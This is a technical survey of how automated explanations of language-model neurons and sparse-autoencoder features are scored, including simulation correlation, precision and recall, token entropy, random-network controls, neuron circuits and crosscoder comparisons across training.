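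## Scoring a summary by prediction and by intervention (2021 to 2026)

A word list or written description of a neuron nearly always fits the text it came from. A harder test is to use the summary to predict the neuron's activation at every token of new text and compare the predictions with the real activations. Since 2023, researchers have mostly had large language models write the summaries and make the predictions.

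### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied this test to all 307,200 feed-forward neurons of GPT-2 XL, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters. Their procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives excerpts that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation at each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
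2. GPT-4 receives only the explanation and some other excerpts, and predicts the activation at each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

The predictions use a scale from 0 to 10. As *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes, Bills and colleagues set negative activations to zero and converted the rest to whole numbers on that scale. If $a_t$ is the real activation at token $t$, $\hat a_t$ is the prediction, and a bar marks the mean over all tokens, the score is

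$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Only the pattern of the predictions matters, so doubling them all leaves the score unchanged.

In a shorter announcement with the same title, OpenAI reports that more than 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of explanations scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) recomputed the scores for a sample of 400 neurons and found an average of 0.160.

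A score may be low because GPT-4 misread the excerpts, because the neuron has no short description, or because the simulation misapplied a correct one. To see whether the neurons themselves were the problem, Bills and colleagues also searched for directions in activation space that GPT-4 could explain well. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) report in *Automated Interpretability* that these directions averaged 0.718 in layer 10, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison favours the directions because the search adjusted each one to raise its score, but the gap is large enough to suggest that single neurons are hard to describe.

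### Token look-up tables

Bills and colleagues also compared GPT-4's explanations with a much simpler predictor, a token look-up table. The table stores a neuron's average activation for each token and predicts that average wherever the token occurs.

This most closely resembles a token-activation distribution. TX-Ray divides the averages by their sum, which cannot affect a correlation, but its argmax rule can. TX-Ray averages a neuron's activations only where that neuron had the highest activation, and it has no entry for tokens where the neuron never did. One could still score a TX-Ray distribution the same way, by predicting each token's share wherever it occurs and zero for unlisted tokens. Rethmeier and colleagues tested their distributions by pruning instead.

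There is a limit to how well any table with one number per token can do. On the text that supplied the averages, its correlation with the real activations is

$$r_{\text{table}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance between tokens}}{\text{total variance}}}$$

Word identity explained 94% of the variation in Bau and colleagues' translation neuron 260 and 10% in neuron 464, so look-up tables for these neurons would score about 0.97 and 0.32. The scores would usually be lower on new text, because averages from a few occurrences are unreliable and some tokens would be missing from the tables.

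The table is also a useful standard for judging written explanations. An explanation that predicts no better than the table may be easier to read, but it captures nothing about context. One of Bills's co-authors compared neurons with token baselines and found some with less obvious roles, such as neurons for similes.

*Neuron to Graph* (2023) uses two other tables as baselines. The first stores a token's highest recorded activation instead of its average, so it predicts a strong response to "pitch" everywhere if the neuron responded strongly to it once. The second also stores the five tokens before each token and predicts a response only when the same context recurs. We expect the first to raise many false alarms and the second to miss most responses in new sentences. A single correlation doesn't distinguish these two errors.

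### A list that misses most of a neuron's triggers

Precision and recall separate the two errors. Let $E$ be the set of test inputs that fit a summary, and let $A$ be the set on which the neuron is active. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|E|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap A|}{|A|}$$

Precision falls if the summary includes inputs that leave the neuron inactive, and recall falls if it leaves out inputs that activate the neuron.

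Neuron 5 in Saxena's seven-neuron example shows how a list can be correct and still miss most of what activates a neuron.

| Token | Real activation | In the TX-Ray list | Prediction from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What" | 0.999 | Yes | 1 |
| "is" | 0.652 | No | 0 |
| "your" | 0.159 | No | 0 |
| "name" | 0.741 | No | 0 |
| "?" | 0.476 | No | 0 |

The only token in the list activates the neuron, so precision is 1. But the list contains just one of the five triggers, so recall is 1/5, or 0.2. The correlation of 0.70 would look good on its own, but it is that high because "What" has the highest activation and the example has only five tokens.

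Recall depends on the threshold above which a token counts as active. With a threshold of 0.7, only "What" and "name" count, and recall rises to 0.5. Precision and recall also ignore differences in strength. A list of all five tokens would score 1 on both, even though it would predict the same activation for every token and "What" activates the neuron six times as strongly as "your".

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) measured the precision and recall of GPT-4's best explanations, using a sample of 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 with scores of at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each explanation, placed them in sentences and checked whether the neuron was active. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge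 whether it fitted the explanation.

Mean precision was 0.64, so about a third of the inputs that should have activated a neuron according to its explanation did not. Mean recall was 0.50, so the explanations missed half of the inputs that did activate the neurons. For example, a neuron that GPT-4 had explained as responding to "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but inactive on "Thursday" in another. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, so a stricter threshold might have raised recall and lowered precision. The explanations do contain information, since their F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero when they were paired with random neurons.

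They also show why a poor explanation can get a high correlation. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its explanation is "years 2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues computed a score from ten excerpts, five with very high activations and five random ones. The mistake lowers the score only if "2001" occurs in one of them. If a share $p$ of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

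$$1-(1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

For one excerpt in a thousand, that is 0.5%. The explanation would nearly always get a perfect score, even though half the years it covers do not activate the neuron. A test for precision detects the mistake because it deliberately includes "2001".

### How much the scores depend on the test

The mixture of strongly activating and random excerpts causes another problem. A simulator can get a fair correlation just by recognising which excerpts are the active ones, without identifying the tokens responsible. Chen separates the two abilities with the formula

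$$r = \sqrt{(1-u)(1-v)}\;r_{\text{within}} + \sqrt{uv}\;r_{\text{between}}$$

Here $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation between real and predicted activations after subtracting each excerpt's mean from both, and $r_{\text{between}}$ is the correlation between the excerpts' real and predicted means. The share of variation that lies between excerpts is $u$ for the real activations and $v$ for the predictions.

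OpenAI's published data list the five strongly activating excerpts first. Chen tried a rule that predicts activity at every token of those five and none elsewhere, without reading the text or the explanation. The rule scored 0.227 on average, against 0.160 for GPT-4, and scored higher on 287 of the 400 neurons. GPT-4 was not given this order, so it could not have used the same shortcut. The comparison still shows that a score of 0.2 on this test is not, by itself, evidence of a good explanation.

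A fairer check is to give a simulator the wrong explanations. On the same neurons, a commercial model called Jev scored 0.197 with the right explanations and 0.017 after Chen shuffled them, so it was using their content. The second term of the formula contributed 0.027 of Jev's 0.037 lead over GPT-4, so Jev was mainly better at telling excerpts apart.

The choice of excerpts also makes individual scores unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied features of sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large learned set. In each experiment, they compared scores for about 250 features across different random draws of activating examples. The share of variance in simulation scores due to lasting differences between features was effectively zero in both models tested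 (estimates of -0.02 and -0.05). The ten best-explained features in one draw did not reliably overlap with the ten best in another. Rewording an explanation changed scores much less, and the corresponding shares were 0.86 and 0.93.

Average scores were steadier than the scores of individual features. If the same is true of neurons, a single score is a poor way to identify a well-explained neuron, but an average over many neurons can still be useful for comparing methods.

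### Descriptions from 2025 and 2026

Newer systems write several descriptions for each neuron, as PRISM does, or revise a description after checking it against the activations. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does both. One language model proposes everything a neuron's strongest excerpts might have in common, and others split the proposal into separate conditions and group them. Another model revises the description of each group, and after each attempt it receives the earlier descriptions and their scores.

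| Model | Descriptions per neuron | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5 to 5.5 | 0.33 to 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2 to 2.5 | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 to 2.4 | 0.46 to 0.49 | 0.56 to 0.59 |

The ranges cover four layers of each model. Revision always raised the score by 0.05 to 0.10, with most of the gain in the first five rounds. These scores are well above GPT-4's average of 0.16 on GPT-2 XL, but the comparison does not show that descriptions have improved by that much. *NeuronScope* aims each description at only one group of a neuron's strongly activating texts, which is easier than predicting the neuron's activity in general. Revising a description to raise its score can also overfit it to the texts used for scoring. Shuffled descriptions, as in Chen's test, would be a better baseline.

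Another approach is to train a model to describe internal features directly. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that the best explainers for Llama-3.1-8B's features were that model itself and its variants. The paper used two measures, a simulation score and how closely a new description matched an existing one. The simulation score is more informative, because a model could score well on the other measure by repeating a mistake in the existing description.

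### What a neuron holds and what the network uses

Even a perfect prediction of a neuron's activations would not show how the model uses the neuron. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might help the model capitalise the next word or count sentences. The activations could also contain information that a probe can read but the model does not use.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested whether the neurons that hold the most information about a grammatical property are the ones the model uses. They ranked the 768 neurons in several layers of a multilingual version of BERT in three ways:

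- The linear ranking uses the size of each neuron's weight in a linear probe.
- The Gaussian ranking adds neurons one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves a probe that assumes bell-shaped activations.
- The probeless ranking uses only differences between average activations.

For a property with values such as masculine and feminine, the probeless score of each neuron is

$$r = \sum_{z,z'} |q(z)-q(z')|$$

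where $q(z)$ is its average activation on words with the value $z$. This is close in spirit to TX-Ray, with averages for grammatical values instead of tokens.

The Gaussian ranking was the best at choosing small sets of neurons from which a probe could predict a property. To test whether the model used the highest-ranked neurons, Antverg and Belinkov shifted those neurons' activations from the average for one value of the property towards the average for another, then looked at the word the model predicted. They counted a prediction as a success if it was the same basic word with a different value of the property, such as "made" instead of "makes".

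For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons from the probeless ranking succeeded in 37% of cases. The linear ranking reached 29% with 50 neurons, and the Gaussian ranking reached 25% with 80. For English tense in layer 12, the linear ranking did better than the probeless one, reaching 51% compared with 46%. The Gaussian ranking did worse in most tests, despite its success with probes. The neurons from which a property is easiest to read are therefore not always the best ones for changing it.

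This result shows that these neurons can control gender, but the shifts were large, and the model may rely on the neurons less when their activations are normal. The highest-ranked neuron moved by eight times the difference between its average activations on masculine and feminine words. If those averages were 0.2 and 0.3, its activation would rise by 0.8, probably far outside its usual range.

Setting the same 50 neurons to zero produced no successes and changed only 1% of predictions. In layer 2, Antverg and Belinkov could often set about 400 of the 768 neurons to zero without affecting the output. An unchanged score after pruning is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has no influence.

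Huang and colleagues used normal activations in their intervention. They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", but replaced a neuron's activation with its value from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year to the rest of the network, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024. They did this for groups of neurons, with tasks about numbers, verb tense and capital cities. They chose the neurons at random, by GPT-4's explanations, or by how selectively they responded to the relevant tokens.

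On most tasks, the neurons chosen by GPT-4's explanations did about as well as random ones. The neurons chosen by their response to tokens did far better. In the first layer, changing the top 20% of these had 80% of the effect of changing the whole layer. This is some of the best evidence that token activations can lead researchers to neurons the network uses. However, Huang and colleagues chose these neurons by how strongly they activated on the test inputs themselves, which gave this method an advantage. They also found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer in the expected way, so the result is evidence about groups of hundreds of neurons rather than about the token list for any one neuron.

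Bills and colleagues had proposed an intervention of their own, ablation scoring, which replaces a neuron's activations with the simulated ones. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula as

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x[\text{JSD}(m(x,\,n=s(x)),\ m(x))]}{\mathbb{E}_x[\text{JSD}(m(x,\,n=\mu),\ m(x))]}$$

where $m(x)$ is the model's normal prediction for a text $x$, $s(x)$ is the simulated activation of neuron $n$, $\mu$ is the neuron's mean, and JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, averaged over tokens. The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the model's predictions unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than the mean.

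Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, and Bills and colleagues found that correlation was a reasonable substitute. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* goes too far when it calls correlation a proxy for "causal importance", because even the ablation score depends only on the ratio of the two divergences, not their size. Divergences of 0.004 and 0.010 give a score of 0.6, and so do divergences a thousand times smaller, where the neuron hardly affects the output at all.

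### Describing a neuron by its effect on the output

To learn what a neuron does, one can describe its effect directly. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared two methods of doing this against the usual method, which bases the description on text that strongly activates the neuron. They studied neurons in Llama-3.1-8B Instruct and sparse-autoencoder features in three other models.

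Their first method, VocabProj, multiplies the neuron's output weights $v$ by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to score possible next tokens:

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v)$$

LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step. The highest and lowest entries of $w$ show which tokens the neuron promotes and suppresses. This method needs no corpus, but it ignores any effect that passes through later layers. The second method, TokenChange, includes those effects by fixing the neuron at a high value while the model reads 32 short random texts, then recording which tokens' scores change most. For both methods, a language model turns the tokens into a description.

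They tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not, and the description passed if the neuron's mean activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the model containing the neuron generated text with that neuron amplified, and then with each of two random neurons amplified instead. A judge model picked which of the three sets of text matched the description, and would be right a third of the time by chance.

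Descriptions from activating text generally did better on the input test, and those from output tokens on the output test, often by 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining all three methods usually gave the best results on both. The input test is lenient because a description passes however small the difference in activation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the output test as fairly noisy. Amplification, like Antverg and Belinkov's large shifts, may not reflect a neuron's normal role.

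One feature was active mainly on text about business and competition, and it promoted words about war. Together these suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would reveal alone. In a sample of 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests, the input and output descriptions were similar for 41%. For 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, for another 23% the output description was more general, and for 13% they had no clear relation.

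*ADAG* (2026) uses one language model to describe the text that activates a neuron, and another to describe the continuations that the neuron promotes or suppresses, using a score from -10 to 10 for each. A token-activation distribution could also list the tokens that a neuron makes more or less likely beside the tokens that activate it.

Output descriptions can also reveal gaps in a corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features of Gemma 2 that had never been active on the recorded text, and built prompts from the tokens and descriptions that their two methods produced. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the model's main stream of activations and 9.1% of those from its feed-forward layers. Many of the successful prompts contained only a start marker and one token, so these features may not need text about an unusual subject to activate. Repeating the test with random tokens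 would show how much the output descriptions contributed.

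## Token distributions of learned features and of untrained networks (2022 to 2026)

The idea of superposition, that a network can represent more features than it has neurons, led many researchers to doubt that the neuron was the right unit to summarise. A feature here is a property of the text that the network represents, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. If many features share the same neurons, even an accurate token list for one neuron mixes parts of several features.

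### More features than neurons

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, trace the idea to toy networks that Elhage and colleagues studied in 2022. Each feature in these networks has a direction in activation space. The layer's activations are the sum of these directions, each scaled by the feature's current value:

$$h = \sum_i f_i\, w_i$$

where $f_i$ is the value of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its direction. A layer with two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles, so a third has to overlap with the others. In this hypothetical layer, three features each respond to one word:

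| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "horse" | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| "violin" | -0.87 | 0.50 |
| "Tuesday" | 0 | -1 |

Neuron 2 has the same activation for "horse" and "violin", so its token list would make it look polysemantic. The network can still distinguish the words. To read the "horse" feature, it multiplies each activation by the matching number in the "horse" row and adds the results. This gives about 1 for "horse" and -0.5 for each of the other two words. The -0.5 is interference, and a later layer can remove it by setting negative values to zero.

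Superposition fails when several features are active at once. If the layer represents "horse" and "violin" together, its activations are 0 and 1, and both features read as 0.5. It therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning each is inactive most of the time.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that features at right angles to each other can produce polysemantic neurons if their directions do not line up with the neurons. For example, if two features have directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, -0.71), neuron 1 responds to both, although the features do not interfere with each other.

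Superposition also seems to vary with depth. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes for over 100 features in seven language models, limiting each probe to a few neurons. Small combinations of neurons represented many features in superposition in early layers, while some features of the wider context seemed to have their own neurons in middle layers.

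### From neurons to learned features

If features are directions, one can try to recover the directions from recorded activations. A sparse autoencoder does this with two steps:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first step turns the layer's activations $h$ into a much longer list $z$, and the second uses $z$ to produce $\hat h$, an approximate copy of $h$. Training makes $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping most of $z$ at zero, either with a penalty or by allowing only a fixed number of entries to be active. Each position in $z$ is a learned feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, using 73,728 features, 32 times the number of activations in the layer.

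Researchers mostly summarise learned features the same way they summarised neurons. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives two ways to interpret a feature: finding the inputs that activate it most, or intervening along its direction. A token-activation distribution is easier to calculate for a feature than for a neuron. Feature activations are usually zero or positive, so there is no need for an argmax rule to avoid the negative values that caused trouble for Saxena.

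In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) studied features at six points in the training of a 1.8-billion-parameter Japanese-English model. They trained a separate autoencoder at each point and collected up to 50 texts that most activated each feature. For 100 features per point, they judged by hand whether these texts shared a token, shared a meaning or had nothing clear in common. At step 100, the features seemed to respond to random fragments. At step 10,000, one responded to the token "known" and another to a Japanese word for equipment. By the end of training, one responded to descriptions of substances in both languages, such as "colorless liquid" and "odorless solid".

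A token list would describe the "known" feature well and the substance feature poorly. The training method may also affect how many features a token list describes well. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) explains that training an autoencoder on one token at a time rewards it for capturing wording and formatting as well as meaning, all with the same small number of active features. The paper trains on longer chunks of text instead and reports more features for high-level concepts.

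### Token entropy

Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, reduced a neuron's token distribution to one number, its token entropy. Leaving out the index for the layer, the calculation is

$$\mu_{k,d} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,d_i=d} h_k(i), \qquad p_{k,d} = \frac{\mu_{k,d}}{\sum_{d'}\mu_{k,d'}}, \qquad H_k = -\sum_d p_{k,d}\log p_{k,d}$$

where $h_k(i)$ is the activation of neuron $k$ at position $i$, $d_i$ is the token there, and $N$ is the number of tokens in the whole corpus. The entropy is 0 if the neuron responds to a single token, and rises as its activation spreads over more tokens.

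This closely resembles TX-Ray's distribution, but it includes all activations instead of only the winning ones, and it divides by the size of the corpus instead of the number of times the token occurs. $\mu_{k,d}$, which Takahashi and colleagues call the mean response to a token, is effectively a sum, because $N$ is the same for every token and cancels in the next step. The result is each token's share of the neuron's total activation, so frequent tokens weigh more.

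Suppose a corpus of 100 tokens contains "the" 90 times and "horse" and "saddle" five times each. Neuron A has the same activation for every token, and neuron B responds only to the two words about riding. Entropies are in bits.

| Neuron | Activation for "the" | "horse" | "saddle" | Token entropy | Entropy with averages per occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.57 | 1.58 |
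| B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Neuron A is completely unselective, but its shares are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 because "the" is so common. Its token entropy is therefore lower than neuron B's, and the formula wrongly ranks it as more selective. Averages per occurrence give the right order. Such reversals should be rarer in real text, where no single token is this dominant, but an unselective neuron always gets the entropy of the corpus's word frequencies rather than the maximum possible value.

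TX-Ray has the opposite weakness. In the earlier example, where "zeppelin" occurred once and "the" 10,000 times, TX-Ray gave each word a share of 0.5. Takahashi and colleagues' formula would give "zeppelin" about 0.0001, so one stray occurrence could hardly change the distribution.

They applied the measure to ordinary 24-layer transformers and to a new kind that they call a TopK language model, in which most layers keep the 64 largest activations and set the rest to zero. This resembles the argmax rule, but it happens inside the network, so later layers never receive the discarded activations. With TX-Ray, the LSTM still uses the activations that TX-Ray ignores.

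| Part of the network | Ordinary model | TopK model |
|---|---|---|
| First layers | 9.3 to 9.5 | 6 to 7 |
| From layer 5 onwards | Sharp drop in layers 5 to 7, then a gradual rise | 6 to 7 |
| Near the output | 8 to 9 | Sharp rise in the last two layers, which keep all activations |

Takahashi and colleagues interpret the ordinary model's pattern as broad responses at first, then specialisation, then more abstract responses. They do not state the base of the logarithm, so the size of their entropy values is hard to judge. An entropy of 9.4 corresponds to about 680 equally weighted tokens in base 2 and about 12,000 with natural logarithms. They also do not say how to treat negative activations, which the ordinary model has and the formula cannot handle.

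The TopK model's entropy is lower partly because the model limits how many neurons can be active. If only 64 of 1,024 neurons can be active at a token, the average neuron is active at one token in 16, so its distribution covers fewer tokens. With 2,048 neurons, the average neuron is active at one token in 32, and entropy was lower in this wider model. Recalculating the ordinary model's entropy from only the top 64 recorded activations at each token would show how much of the difference remains.

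The design also reduced performance. In the wider model, perplexity rose from 9.33 to 11.63, and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 64% to 33%. Takahashi and colleagues nevertheless describe the differences on their benchmarks as just a few points.

Their model has the advantage that a neuron keeps its index across layers and throughout training. During the first 1,000 steps, neuron 894 responded selectively to "work" only in lower layers, but later it did so in nearly all layers. When they amplified it in layer 22, a story that began "Once upon a time" turned to a power plant and a huge engine. This fits the physical sense of "work" better than the sense of employment, and the two can't be told apart from the token alone.

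### Readable features in untrained networks

The change in token lists during training suggests that they reflect learning, but this needs a comparison with a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made one with the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of each model:

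- The trained version is the normal model.
- Three random versions have either the weights from before training or new random weights. One of them keeps the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input.
- The control has trained weights, but receives new random numbers at every occurrence of a token, so "horse" never looks the same twice.

A language model wrote an explanation for each of 100 features per autoencoder. It then used only the explanation to predict whether marked tokens in new examples activated the feature. This substitute for simulation scoring takes less compute.

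In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In small models, the random versions did worse. The random versions' features could still look sensible. One untrained model had a feature for "trainers", whose strongest examples included people who train others, training equipment and running shoes. Another random network had a feature for "Stark", with examples about Starkville in Mississippi, the company Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark.

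These features respond to the token regardless of its meaning. A network with random weights can produce them because each token always enters as the same list of numbers, and the random calculations preserve some of that information. An autoencoder can then learn a feature that detects it. When the control removes this consistency, the readable features disappear.

Heap and colleagues then measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over tokens. They took the feature's strongest examples, added up its activation on each token, scaled the totals to sum to 1 and calculated the entropy. The entropy is 0 bits for a feature active only on "Stark" and 2 bits for one with equal totals on four tokens.

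| Version | Explanation scores in the largest model | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | High | Rises in later layers |
| Random | Similar | Mostly lower, without the same rise |
| Control | Near chance | High in all layers |

So the token distribution distinguished trained from untrained networks, while the explanation scores did not. High entropy alone does not show that a network was trained, since the control had the highest entropy. Only the trained model had features with both high entropy and good explanations. These features responded to many different tokens for a reason that a reader could put into words. The entropy covers only each feature's strongest examples, so a feature that looks specific to "Stark" may respond more weakly to other tokens.

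A readable token list from TX-Ray is therefore not by itself evidence of learning. Single-token lists are the weakest evidence, because random networks readily produce such features. A neuron for "great", "superb" and "gorgeous" is better evidence, since these words have little in common except their meaning. However, the result for random networks concerns autoencoder features in transformers. An LSTM's activations also depend on its running memory, so random LSTM neurons may follow tokens less closely. Running TX-Ray on the network before its first epoch would show whether they do, and would also test the claim about parts of speech.

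Heap and colleagues' result is in tension with that of Inaba and colleagues, who found mostly uninterpretable features in a model trained for only 100 steps. Heap and colleagues studied untrained models, and the two studies also differ in their choice of model, autoencoder and judge (people in one, a language model in the other). Neither study shows which of these differences explains the tension.

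Korznikov and colleagues used trained language models and introduced randomness in the autoencoder instead. In one version, they started with random feature directions and trained them while keeping each direction's cosine similarity to its starting point at 0.8 or above. Using explanations of these features, a language model could tell activating from non-activating text with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for a normal autoencoder and 50% for guessing.

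They conclude that the usual tests cannot show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. But "near random" overstates how random these directions are. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of up to 0.6 with some other chosen direction, whereas two random directions in this layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so there is still a lot of room for learning. When they instead fixed at random what activated each feature, only about 30% of features exceeded 70% accuracy.

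Their test with artificial data is more worrying for autoencoders. They built activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%, although all four explained 71% of the variation in the activations. The features that the autoencoders recovered were almost all among the most common. Token lists from such an autoencoder would leave out most of the rare features without any sign that they were missing.

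### The case for neurons

Neurons have the advantage of being part of the network, whereas an autoencoder only approximates it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers gave up on neurons too soon. Their team at Transluce, an AI research organisation, compared neurons with autoencoder features as parts of a circuit, a small set of components that accounts for a particular behaviour.

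The main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Let $m$ be the difference between its scores for the right and wrong verbs. A circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{intact model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where $m(\text{circuit})$ is the difference when every neuron outside the circuit stays at its mean, and $m(\text{nothing})$ is the difference when all of them do. If $m$ is 4 in the intact model, 0 with everything at its mean and 3.8 with only the circuit working normally, faithfulness is 0.95. Completeness uses the same formula with the circuit at its mean and the rest working, so a good circuit scores near 1 on the first measure and near 0 on the second.

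A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to both values and was about as small as the circuits made from autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had used the feed-forward layer's output, where the second matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Using the intermediate activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method for estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with the autoencoders.

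This does not refute superposition, because two hundred neurons may be enough for one grammatical choice while each also takes part in many other behaviours. The sentences were also short and built from templates.

A second experiment used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this question, the method found 257 influential neurons. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's answer. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name another state's capital.

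A single neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions. Its automatic description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". A token-activation distribution for this neuron would presumably give "is" a large share, which would tell a reader very little. The result is therefore stronger evidence that neurons are useful units for tracing causes than that token lists describe them well.

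Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret. Their follow-up, *ADAG*, automates much of the work of describing and grouping the neurons.

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise between neurons and learned features, so far only for image models. It splits a polysemantic neuron according to which neurons in the previous layer activate it. Suppose a neuron responds to violins and dogs, and its input weights are 0.6 from a neuron for strings, 0.4 from one for fur and 0.2 from one for edges. The violin part gets weights of 0.6, 0 and 0.1, and the dog part gets 0, 0.4 and 0.1. The parts always add up to the original neuron's value, so the network's output does not change. If the method works for text, each part could have its own token list.

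### Comparing a model before and after training

Sparse autoencoders make it harder to follow learning over time. Two autoencoders trained at different points can produce different features in a different order, so features with the same index need not correspond. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one set of features for several versions of a model at once. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, give the calculation as

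$$z = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W_{\text{enc}}^{c}\,x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat x_c = W_{\text{dec}}^{c}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}^{c}$$

Here $x_c$ holds the activations of version $c$ for a given token, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. All versions read the same text and share the feature activations $z$, but each has its own matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^c$ for rebuilding its activations. Every feature therefore has a separate direction in each version. The length of that direction shows how strongly the feature is present there, and the usual comparison between two versions is

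$$\frac{\|w_{\text{after}}\|}{\|w_{\text{before}}\|+\|w_{\text{after}}\|}$$

If the length is 0.2 before training and 0.6 after, the result is 0.75. A value near 0 means the feature has disappeared, a value near 0.5 means both versions share it, and a value near 1 means it is new.

The crosscoder can show a change in a feature's direction that the Hellinger distance between token lists does not measure. If a feature still responds to "great" and "superb" after fine-tuning, but its direction has changed so that it now affects other parts of the network, the token lists are the same and their distance is 0. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses directions to sort the features that a model shares with its retrained version into ones that training preserved, amplified, weakened or redirected.

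Bayazit and colleagues add a measure of how much each version uses a feature. They estimate how much setting the feature to zero would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb, and call this its indirect effect, $\text{IE}_c$. The relative indirect effect is

$$\frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'}|\text{IE}_{c'}|}$$

They applied it to Pythia 1B after about 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. The table shows how the total effect of four features is split among these three checkpoints.

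| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man", as a noun or inside a word such as "manned" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The "man" feature mattered at the first and last points but hardly at all in between, which a list of the tokens that activate it could not show. Because the measure uses absolute values, a feature that helps at one point and harms at another looks like one that helps at both. It also uses shares, so a feature with a tiny effect everywhere can still have a share of 0.99. Bayazit and colleagues reduce this second problem by examining only the ten features with the largest effects at each point. They still name the features by reading the text that activates them most, which is an uncertain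 method.

Researchers have since adapted crosscoders to other comparisons. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) follows features as a model learns one task after another, the situation Saxena studied with summed activations. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves some features for each of two unrelated models. It found a feature in Alibaba's Qwen that controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, and one in Meta's Llama for American exceptionalism.

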